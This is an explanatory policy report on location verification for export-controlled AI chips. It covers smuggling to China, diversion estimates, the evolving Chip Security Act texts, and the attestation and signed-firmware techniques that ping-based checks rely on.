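# Location verification mandates for export-controlled AI chips

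## Why governments want to know where exported AI chips are

Location verification is any method that lets an outside party check where an AI chip is, or at least that it is not in a forbidden place. The idea comes from US export controls, which have restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China since 2022. Chips sold lawfully to buyers in other countries have continued to reach China. In 2025, members of Congress introduced bills, most notably the Chip Security Act, that would require exported chips to have some way of showing that they have not been moved to a prohibited country.

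### What the controls cover

A controlled AI chip is a data-centre accelerator (a processor built for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI models need) that companies may not ship to some destinations without US authorisation. US regulations list these products mainly under two classifications, 3A090 for the chips themselves and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The rules restrict chips above certain performance thresholds, and Chinese companies routinely buy slower, older designs (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Most of the chips in dispute come from Nvidia, the Californian company whose H100 chip analysts use as a unit of computing power.

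The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs and enforces these controls. It imposed the first broad set in October 2022, to keep China from using advanced computing for nuclear weapons, intelligence work and surveillance, and tightened them a year later. It has since loosened them for some chips. After President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, BIS wrote a rule permitting case-by-case licences for chips up to that level of performance, as IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) describes. An H200 in Shanghai may therefore be legal or smuggled, and inspectors can tell which only from its paperwork.

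An exporter needs a licence or must qualify for an exception. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists what a checker would compare with that authorisation: the chip's classification number, the electronic export filing, the invoice, the purchase order and a statement of who will use the goods and for what. The parties, quantities and destinations must all match. An authorisation therefore covers one transaction, with a stated buyer, place and purpose. Diversion means moving a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that its authorisation does not cover.

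Control weakens with each resale because the conditions bind people, and each resale puts different people in charge of the chips. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will run them, but many go through server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, or through a few large distributors who supply many small, scattered resellers. Once a reseller has sold the chips on, Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builder are liable for what happens next only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. They must look into warning signs in a deal and may not deliberately stay ignorant. The foreign reseller remains liable because, under US law, the obligation follows the goods. BIS can fine such a firm on its own authority, but arresting its directors requires extradition, and inspecting its records usually requires a foreign government's help.

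BIS's own records do not fill the gap. Licence applications and export filings add up what exporters have shipped; they do not show what is standing in a given data centre today. (Operators in one special programme, the Data Center Validated End Users, do have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.)

### How chips leave the lawful channel

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual smuggling route in an interview for Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A company in Malaysia or another third country lawfully imports the chips. The company is either a shell or a distributor selling to one, and the end user named in its paperwork is often fictitious. The chips are then relabelled and sent on to China, and the shell disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips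 to 10,000. In a Florida case that Gerut describes, prosecutors alleged that the front was a Tampa property company and that 400 Nvidia A100s, an older controlled model, reached China through Thailand and Malaysia. In Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, the authorities accuse nine people of arranging the unauthorised export of 130 servers declared as bound for Japan. Seventy-four of the servers reached China.

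A location check would be most useful at the end of the smuggling route, when someone in China plugs the chip in. Either the chip's replies would arrive too slowly to place it in Malaysia, or it would fail to report when required. By then the chip would be gone, but the authorities would have a lead to the importer, who may still have orders outstanding. The check would find nothing wrong at import, when the chip is in the location listed on its papers. It also would not expose the shell company, because the problem there is the company's identity. Avellar and Grunewald expect remote timing checks to detect little during shipping and storage, because the chip is normally switched off and cannot reply. Fresh labels would not defeat a remote check, which can rely on an identity stored inside the chip.

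Chinese companies can also use controlled chips without importing them. For example, a cloud company can install Nvidia servers in Malaysia and rent them to customers in China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes this practice as generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The US government has recently moved to close this loophole, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Location checks would not detect this use, since they would correctly show that the chips had not moved.

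### The scale of diversion, and Nvidia's account of it

The most careful public estimate, in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The 660,000 figure would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

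Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. For the first, its analysts compiled every allegation from 2024 and 2025 that they could find in indictments and press investigations, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered that total to account for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators and reporters detect between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, most likely about a quarter, a figure that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of black-market vendors that reporters had counted by a plausible yearly volume for each, from about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. This gave 700,000. The published figure combines the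 two estimates.

The detection rate and the case list are both uncertain. A detection rate of 10% implies a total eight times as large as a rate of 80% does, and Epoch AI concedes that the evidence does not allow a confident choice between them. Two cases, the Super Micro prosecution and Megaspeed, account for roughly 250,000 of the list's 282,000 H100-equivalents. In the Super Micro prosecution, the defendant whose plea Gerut reports has pleaded not guilty. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, denies smuggling.

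Evidence outside court cases also points to smuggling. China's customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' trade figures can differ for other reasons, so the gap is only suggestive. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, documented far less from shipping and procurement records: 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes bought in about six months. It counted only chips that the records mention explicitly, and says the result is almost certainly an understatement.

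A high estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, which in November 2026 put the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power. Tom's Hardware calculated that this would equal 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, Nvidia's newer and faster model, or 2.1 million if all were H200s, both above the top of Epoch AI's range. These figures are too high if the 1.5 gigawatts also include power for servers and cooling, and SemiAnalysis has not published its count or method.

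When the trade was still small, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that smuggling was to be expected. Its successor, CNAS (2025), estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval that Epoch AI reports as 20,000 to 800,000. The evidence included 132 listings for controlled chips found on three Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers from this report, so the closeness of the two estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks.

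For a long time Nvidia disputed that its chips were being diverted. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* recounts his argument that the servers are too big to smuggle. A spokesperson also told Gerut that diverted systems are "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia will not service them. These are reasons smuggling should be hard, but no published count supported them. The Taiwanese case undermined the argument about size, because the accused allegedly moved the servers with forklifts and shipping containers.

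Huang dropped his general denial of chip smuggling on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He added that he had first suspected diversion "around 2025" (IBTimes UK, *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*). He still maintains that Nvidia never knowingly diverted anything, that the leaks occur far down a complicated supply chain, among "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026), and that Nvidia has found no proof against Megaspeed.

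The Megaspeed dispute is about whether all the chips the company imported can be accounted for. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to late 2025. When Nvidia audited it at the US government's request, Grunewald writes, Nvidia found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000, and two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that visits to further warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there, and outsiders cannot check either account. If Nvidia is right, the total in Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations falls by about two-fifths, to some 170,000 H100-equivalents, which is still a large number. Epoch's model already allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

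Most parties to the dispute have a stake in it. Nvidia wants to keep selling in Asia. Culper Research is a short-seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall. Its report, cited by the Senate Banking Committee, alleges that China drove more than a fifth of Nvidia's latest annual revenue from computing chips, partly through smuggling.

### What a location check has to establish

The phrase "location verification" covers several tasks of quite different difficulty. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne distinguish them in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, and the ones that matter most for export control come down to three questions:

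1. Is the chip outside the countries where it must not be?
2. Is the chip at the site that its owner declared?
3. Where is the chip, with no declaration to start from?

Showing that a chip is outside China is by far the easiest of these with the remote method that Brass and Aarne favour, in which a trusted server at a known location exchanges messages with the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. If that limit is less than the distance from the server to the Chinese border, the chip is not in China, and it does not matter whether it is in Johor or Kuala Lumpur. One well-placed server may be enough. The holder gains nothing by delaying the reply, since that only makes the chip look farther away.

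To confirm that a chip is at its declared site, a verifier needs a registry of each chip's identifier, owner and authorised location, and enough precision to tell that site from its neighbours. Finding a chip without a declared site is harder, because the verifier has to combine timings from several servers and internet traffic can take indirect routes. Brass and Aarne describe a packet from Moscow to New York that might travel 11,050 km, although the straight-line distance is about 7,500 km. They estimate that timing methods are precise to between 10 and 1,000 km. That is often enough to tell countries apart, but a regulator looking for large undeclared clusters of chips would need to locate them to within a few kilometres. Even telling countries apart can be difficult near borders, since Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. A chip that is provably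 outside China may still have passed to a user its licence does not cover.

How secure a location check has to be depends on who is trying to cheat it. Brass and Aarne use three classes of adversary from earlier work by Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, based on how much the adversary will spend and how much it minds being caught. A minimally adversarial chip holder, such as a US technology company, will spend little and strongly wants to avoid being caught. A covertly adversarial one, such as an international shell company or a firm with suspicious ties to a hostile government, will spend substantial sums but still wants to stay hidden. An openly adversarial one, such as a rogue state or its intelligence service, will spend very heavily and does not care about being caught.

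Satellite positioning might be enough for the US company, which has a reputation to lose, but it would not be enough for the shell company, because researchers have built equipment for about $200 that fakes GPS signals. Brass and Aarne think only provably secure hardware or software would be enough against a state.

Most of the smuggling cases involve people who hid what they were doing, which puts them in the covert class. The Chinese companies and laboratories that end up with the chips are harder to classify. Reselling controlled chips is not illegal inside China, and GZERO Media notes that purchases by universities there are public record. These buyers have little reason to fear discovery, but they also lack an intelligence service's budget.

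## What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, which would make the Secretary of Commerce require anti-diversion checks on exported AI chips, was close to becoming law in early December 2026. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US military policy bill, and Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, gave it on 3 December. The article's unnamed sources also said that the chip measures had changed little in the negotiations. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but negotiators had not yet published the final version of this one, and neither chamber had voted on it.

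### From two bills to a clause in the defence bill

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the first version, S.1705, on 8 May 2025. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, which Scott chairs, and Legilist's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*, lists no action on it since. That is why Scott's consent mattered so much. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, a week later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) names its first eight backers, four Republicans and four Democrats. One of the Democrats, Bill Foster of Illinois, had planned his own bill, which would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up.

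A draft replacement text followed on 15 July 2025. Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices work with industry to explore how location verification features on advanced chips could keep them out of countries of concern. The sponsors have since cited the Plan in support of the bill. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga describes the bill as directly supporting the Plan, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, credits it with "implementing location verification". The Plan did not ask Congress to mandate location verification, however. By 11 November 2026 the administration had engaged with lawmakers on the Act and its companion bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers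 push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Huizenga first tried to attach the Act to a defence bill in August 2025, but the attempt failed. His discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), still contained the drafters' bracketed queries, including one about what record the Secretary was supposed to keep. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, another tracker, records a vote of 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Neither account mentions any opposition.

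Huizenga submitted a new amendment to the next defence bill on 28 June 2026, and in July the senators managing their chamber's version also decided to include the Act. *Tech* (2026), a news report reprinted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, called this a big win for China hawks but noted that Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the Iran war. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two texts. After the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive broke in November, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final bill. Scott first publicly backed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott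 Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico.

### From fitted trackers to any reliable check

The 2025 bills and the 2026 texts have the same name and purpose but would impose different duties. The table lists the main clauses.

| | May 2025, as introduced | July and August 2025 drafts | March 2026, House committee | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What must be in place** | Chips "outfitted with" mechanisms that implement location verification | Chips "secured by" mechanisms that implement (July) or permit (August) location verification | Chips secured by a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted them to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, to the extent consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations |
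| **Deadline** | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| **Permitted means** | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism | Four listed kinds | Four listed kinds | Four listed kinds, with the company statement and the catch-all item reworded since 2025 |
| **Reporting** | Licence holders must report credible signs of a wrong place, a wrong user or tampering | The same | The final rule must include a duty to report failed checks | The final rule may include such a duty |
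| **Stronger mechanisms later** | Assessment within one year; the Secretary must then require those found appropriate | Assessment within two years; must require | Assessment within two years; may require | Assessment within two years; may require |

The May 2025 wording treats location verification as a feature of the chip, to be installed within 180 days of enactment and before the chip leaves the country. Cotton's bill, which the U.S. Congress publishes alongside Huizenga's, has the same clause. The July draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), doubled the time and replaced "outfitted with" by "secured by". This change is important because "secured by" can cover an auditor's visit, while "outfitted with" cannot. The draft was also the first to list audits and company certifications among the permitted mechanisms.

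In the July and August drafts, the last item on the list allowed any other mechanism that could achieve "geolocation verification with significant confidence". By June 2026, that item no longer required location verification. It covered any mechanism that showed with significant confidence that the chip had not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary names.

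The 2026 duty is narrower than the 2025 bill's in one respect, as it covers only diversion to a destination of concern. The 2025 bill would have required licence holders to report a chip that turned up at the wrong address or with the wrong user, even in a friendly country. If a Malaysian buyer passed its chips to an unauthorised company in Indonesia, the transfer would still breach the export rules, but the mechanism the Act requires would not have to detect it.

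By August 2025, the drafters had also removed some ideas that were more intrusive. The original House text required the Secretary to study workload verification, which means checking what computations a chip is running, and ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips.

Huizenga says technical assistance from the administration and feedback from industry helped develop the bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, blames the longer deadlines on pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, but presents this as an assumption.

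### The June 2026 text: duties and deadlines

The fullest version from 2026 is Huizenga's June amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The final wording may differ from it. It gives the Secretary, who would act with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, a series of tasks that all count from the date of enactment. If the president signs the defence bill in the last days of December 2026, the dates fall roughly as follows:

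- **At once:** the Secretary begins to assess which mechanisms could work and what they would cost, consulting chip companies, security experts and academics.
- **210 days (late July 2027):** the Secretary reports to Congress on the mechanisms to be proposed, with a roadmap for introducing them.
- **270 days (late September 2027):** the Secretary publishes proposed regulations for comment.
- **One year (late December 2027):** the final rule is due, and covered chips sent abroad must be secured by a mechanism.
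- **Two years (late December 2028), then yearly for three years:** the Secretary assesses whether the mechanisms need strengthening. Any stronger requirement may follow up to two years after an assessment.

The department would have about 95 days between the proposed and final rules to collect comments and revise the text. The final rule and the requirement are due on the same day, so exporters would have no guaranteed period to adapt. Rehman objects that the process is too slow, and points out that improved mechanisms might not be mandatory until about four years after enactment. However, the dates are deadlines, and the Secretary could act sooner.

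The first rule can require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so a technique that first becomes workable in mid-2027 would have to wait for the later assessments. The signing date therefore matters somewhat in the dispute over ping-based checks, which time a chip's replies. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Infeasibility became harder to argue on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location-tracking software.

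The other phrase, in the June wording, limits the requirement to what the Secretary recommends in the 210-day report. The limit in the March wording was "to the maximum extent practicable", which outsiders could have tested against the state of the technology. The Secretary still has limited discretion, because the recommended mechanisms must be feasible, cost-effective and effective at detecting diversion and smuggling.

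The duty would apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. On the natural reading, chips already in foreign data centres in December 2027 would not be covered until someone moved or sold them. The Secretary would have a separate power to verify the ownership and location of chips already exported and to keep a registry of each chip's location and current user. Everyone from the designer to the distributor could be required to supply this information, whereas the 2025 bill covered only holders of export authorisations. The Secretary would not have to keep the registry, though Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks it should be compulsory.

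### Four ways to comply

A "chip security mechanism" in the June text can be any of four things.

The first is a periodic on-site audit or inventory at the buyer's approved destination. The text does not specify how often this must happen, or require that the auditor be independent or arrive unannounced. Rehman objects mainly to the word "periodic", because buyers who know the date can move incriminating goods before the inspectors come. Nuclear inspectors also make short-notice visits for this reason. Commerce could require surprise inspections in its rule, but the definition does not require it to.

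The second is a periodic statement from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips. The text calls this an attestation, though engineers use that word for a cryptographic proof that the chip itself produces. The company can be a US-headquartered firm, its subsidiary, or another entity that the Secretary finds reliable. The Secretary must be satisfied that the US firm or its subsidiaries keep continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. This condition mentions only US-headquartered firms and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether a reliable foreign company could use this route on its own, or what it would have to prove.

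The third is ping-based location verification using a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware. The fourth is any other mechanism or combination of mechanisms that the Secretary determines can verifiably show, with significant confidence, that the chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern.

The Secretary may require different mechanisms from different regions and companies according to the risk of diversion.

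### Which chips, and what the Act rules out

The June text covers products under the two main classifications, 3A090 and 4A090. It adds 5A002.z and related ".z" entries, which cover products that the regulations list for another reason, such as encryption, but that also meet the AI-chip thresholds. It also includes "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" products, so a chipmaker could not easily avoid the requirements by changing a design slightly.

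The act would exempt products neither designed nor marketed for data centres, including gaming cards fast enough to need a licence. It would also exempt ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. A factory that makes chips to other companies' designs would have no duties under the mechanism requirement. None of the requirements would apply to chips inside the United States.

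Under the Act's "rules of construction", nothing in it may be construed to direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. A kill switch would let someone disable the chip remotely, and geofencing would disable or restrict it outside an allowed area. The rules also bar reading the Act as mandating location verification that requires physical changes to hardware.

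Supporters overstate these provisions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal of the bill's critics, claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors. The provision establishes only that the Act does not require them, so Nvidia could still install a kill switch voluntarily without violating it. Another rule of construction preserves the Secretary's other export-control enforcement powers, so the Act does not settle whether the department could demand such a feature under existing law.

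The hardware provision changed between versions in a way that helps ping-based checks. Under the 2025 drafts, the act could not be read as requiring "hardware-based" location verification, which might have excluded a method that relied on a secret key already stored in the chip. The June version rules out only a mandate that would need physical changes, so software that uses existing security features would be allowed.

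The Secretary could also waive the Act's requirements to protect US competitiveness, because buyers might otherwise turn to foreign chips that come without tracking. The Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export-control powers have not dealt with a sufficient supply of foreign chips outside the Act's reach. The Secretary would also have to give Congress a detailed quantitative justification at least 30 days beforehand, up from seven in the 2025 drafts, but Congress would not have to approve the waiver.

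### Ten thousand chips in Malaysia

Suppose that in 2028 a US cloud company and a Malaysian operator each import 10,000 covered chips for data centres in Johor. Both would first have to satisfy the ordinary export rules. These include the limits on shipments to Malaysia and its neighbours that the Commerce Department announced on 17 November 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

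The US company would probably choose the company statement. It would have to satisfy the department that it runs the data centre, controls access, supervises repairs and knows what happens to broken chips. It would then periodically declare that all 10,000 chips are accounted for, without needing inspectors to visit or servers to query the chips. If it rented space in a building guarded by a local landlord, it would have to persuade the department that its control was still secure enough. If it later sold 2,000 of the chips to a local firm, the sale would be a transfer within Malaysia, and those chips would need to be secured in some other way unless the buyer also qualified.

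The Malaysian operator would have fewer easy choices. It could ask the Secretary to find it reliable, despite the uncertainty over the control condition described above, or it could accept audits. At eight chips to a server, auditors would have to find and identify 1,250 servers. An audit every six months would show that the chips were in Johor on two days a year, and anyone who removed them the day after an audit would have half a year before the next one.

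A landmark server could also query each chip separately, as often as every day. A quick reply would show that a chip was not in China, but not whether it had moved to another building nearby. Chips that failed to reply might be broken, switched off or on their way to China. Under the March text, the final rule had to require a report to BIS once the holder had had reasonable time to resolve the fault. The June text lets the Secretary decide whether anyone must report it.

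The department could lawfully demand only a statement from the US company while requiring audits and daily pings from the Malaysian one. The difference can be defended, because a large US cloud company has a lot to lose from being caught and most known smuggling has run through intermediaries abroad. But a US headquarters is weak evidence that a company is legitimate, since the alleged front in the Florida case was a Tampa company. A front company should fail the control condition because it never meant to operate the chips, but only if someone at the department looks closely enough to notice.

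### Whether it is still a location mandate

The central duty in the June text does not contain the word "location", and some public descriptions of the Act are out of date. According to Eastland, Senator Elizabeth Warren summed up the Act as a requirement that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", which fits the 2025 bill much better than the 2026 one. The Standard describes a duty on chipmakers to track their processors and notify the government of suspected diversion, but the June text does not assign that job to anyone in particular and makes notification optional. Eastland's own summary, a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", is closer to the June text.

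On the day of the visit, an audit locates chips more precisely than a ping does, because an auditor can tell one building from the next. A reliable inventory of chips in Johor proves that they are not in Shenzhen. In that sense, the Act still requires someone to know where exported chips are. But the 2026 texts no longer ensure that the check will take place often, on the chip itself, and without relying on the holder's word.

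How much that costs depends on the Commerce Department. The list already includes audits, company statements and pings, but the mechanism used must enable "reliable verification", and the Secretary could reject a yearly inventory by the buyer's own staff as unreliable. Under the same words, a determined Secretary could require daily pings from every covered chip shipped to Southeast Asia, or an indifferent one could accept paperwork almost everywhere. Supporters can fairly argue that the requirement has to be this flexible to start within a year, with current chips and without hardware changes. The flexibility also makes the 210-day report more important than anything in the statute, because the report will settle which mechanisms the department means to require.

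The same report must also include any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips that carry the mechanisms. The idea goes back to the 2025 bill, which expressed hope for larger and faster shipments to partner countries. For a buyer in Malaysia, easier licensing might be a better reason to accept ping-based checks than the Act's minimum requirement.

### What it would cost

The non-partisan Congressional Budget Office estimates that the version of the bill approved by the House committee would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). It assumes BIS would need ten more full-time staff, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write the rules, process licence applications, find unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

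The estimate is much less informative about the cost to companies. The office found one private-sector mandate, which would require firms that make, sell or transfer advanced chips but need no licence to supply information on request. It judged that this would cost less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year. That cost excludes audits, tracking software and company statements when they are conditions of an export licence. There is no presumption that BIS will approve a licence, so for budget purposes the conditions of a licence are not a mandate, however expensive they are.

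The office expects BIS to deny more licences under the Act, but expects very few additional people or companies to face penalties. The ten staff could handle periodic statements from a few dozen cloud companies, but they could not count servers in Johor themselves. If BIS wanted frequent audits of riskier buyers, it would have to rely on other inspectors or ask Congress for more money.

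## Proving which chip is answering

An auditor who visits a data centre can inspect the servers but may still be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald recount that prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege the defendants set out non-working replicas, with the maker's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. A remote check provides less evidence. The landmark server, the trusted machine that queries the chip, only receives a message and measures how long it took to arrive. If any computer in Johor could have sent that message, a quick reply shows only that there is a computer in Johor, and the chip itself may be in Shenzhen.

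Timing a reply is therefore useless unless only one particular chip could have produced it. Attestation ensures this by using a secret key inside the chip to prove cryptographically which chip is answering and what firmware (built-in, low-level software) it runs. IAPS points out that mobile phone networks use a simpler relative of attestation, in which each handset has a unique number and a network can refuse a phone whose number is on a register of stolen ones. But anyone who learns a handset's number can repeat it, whereas a chip can answer using its secret key without revealing the key.

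### From the factory key to the registry

Attestation relies on a pair of linked keys. The chip holds the private key and signs messages with it. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to produce one. A check on a chip in Johor would go like this:

1. During manufacture, the maker places a private key in the chip. Every chip has a different one.
2. The maker issues a certificate, a statement signed with the maker's own key that the matching public key belongs to this particular chip.
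3. Once the chip is in use, the landmark server sends it a random number that the server has never used before, and starts a clock.
4. The chip signs the random number together with measurements of its firmware and sends the result back. A measurement is a short code computed from the firmware, and any change to the firmware changes the code.
5. The landmark server stops the clock. It checks the signature against the certificate and the certificate against the maker's public key. It also confirms that the maker has not revoked the certificate and compares the firmware measurements with the maker's published values.
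6. The server looks the chip up in the chip registry to see where it should be.

Without the random number, a smuggler could pass the check by recording one valid reply and sending it again after the chip had left. Without the certificate, the smuggler could invent a key. Without the registry, the smuggler could use a genuine chip bought legally elsewhere to answer for the smuggled one.

Nvidia already runs most of this for customers who rent computing power and want to know that a machine is genuine before they put confidential data on it. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and Nvidia, describe how Nvidia's remote service takes a chip's report, fetches the reference values for its firmware, checks the signatures and returns a signed verdict. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the result includes the random number used and the certificates' expiry dates and revocation status.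 Nvidia also supplies a verifier that others can run, so BIS could check the signatures without relying on Nvidia's verdict, although the reference values would still come from Nvidia.

Commercial attestation would need adapting to support a location check. It typically happens once, when a system starts up, as Nvidia explains, and a delay at that point is acceptable. A location check needs the signature inside the timed reply. Otherwise, a chip could attest in the morning and an ordinary processor could answer the timed queries for the rest of the day, so the timings would locate only that processor.

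Most AI accelerators are too specialised to conduct the exchange themselves, so the server's general-purpose processor has to take part. In the implementation plan that IAPS published, this processor handles the communication but may only pass on messages that the accelerator has signed. It must have no way to copy the accelerator's credentials or use them remotely. Moving the accelerator to Shenzhen while leaving the processor in Johor would therefore not hide the move, because every random number would have to travel to Shenzhen and back before the processor could reply. Newer designs that place the two components close together also make them harder to separate.

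### Why an update needs signed firmware

Researchers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100. To put a finished version on chips already sold, Nvidia would have to release an update. Avellar and Grunewald say the update would contain a unique secret key for each chip, protected storage for the key, a narrow connection to the rest of the chip, and software to communicate with the landmark servers. They estimate the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop.

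Such an update is only as trustworthy as the chip's rules for accepting software. A chip that requires signed firmware runs only low-level software that carries the maker's valid digital signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes the usual form, secure boot, in which a device checks the signature at start-up and does not start if the check fails. According to ACM Queue, the H100 has both secure boot and measured boot, which records what the chip loaded so that its signed report can include it. Without signed firmware, a holder could write firmware that kept the chip computing and sent the landmark server the expected replies.

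A signature alone does not stop someone reinstalling firmware that the maker signed before the location feature existed, because that signature remains valid. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number in memory that can only count up, so that the chip refuses anything older. O'Gara and colleagues propose the same rule for digital licences that unlock a chip's computing power, under which the chip would reject any licence numbered lower than the last one it used. The drawback for a maker is that once it raises the minimum, customers cannot go back if the new version is faulty.

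Attestation provides a second defence. The signed reply includes the firmware measurements, so a landmark server can reject a reply from an outdated version. A holder who reinstalled the old firmware would have a chip that worked but failed its location check, which matters only if somebody acts on the failure. This defence can fail if the old version has a security flaw that lets the holder misuse the key or falsify the measurements. The landmark server may then accept the reply, and the only protection left is the chip's own refusal to load that version.

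Customers cannot change a report signed by the chip without detection, but software that runs beside the chip lacks this protection. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, collects its data through a program on the host server. Nvidia publishes the program's source code so that customers can audit it, but they could also change it.

### What the different chips support

Nvidia's chip generations differ considerably in what they can prove, as the table shows for its data-centre chips. Nvidia's attestation features grew out of confidential computing, a mode that shields data from whoever operates the machine.

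| Generation | Signed identity report | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | No confidential-computing mode | Not supported |
| Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | Yes, in confidential-computing mode | Monitoring without attestation |
| Blackwell (B200 and others) | Yes | Monitoring with attestation |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Monitoring with attestation |

Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same process for attesting a single Hopper or Blackwell chip, and Intel (2026) says its own verification service supports both the H100 and the B200. Yet Fleet Intelligence, which runs on Hopper, offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that Hopper's attestation depends on a mode that few operators have set up. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* require minimum firmware versions for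 it and a suitable operating-system kernel on the host. Another possible reason is security. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that Blackwell has stronger attestation and security controls than Hopper or Ampere.

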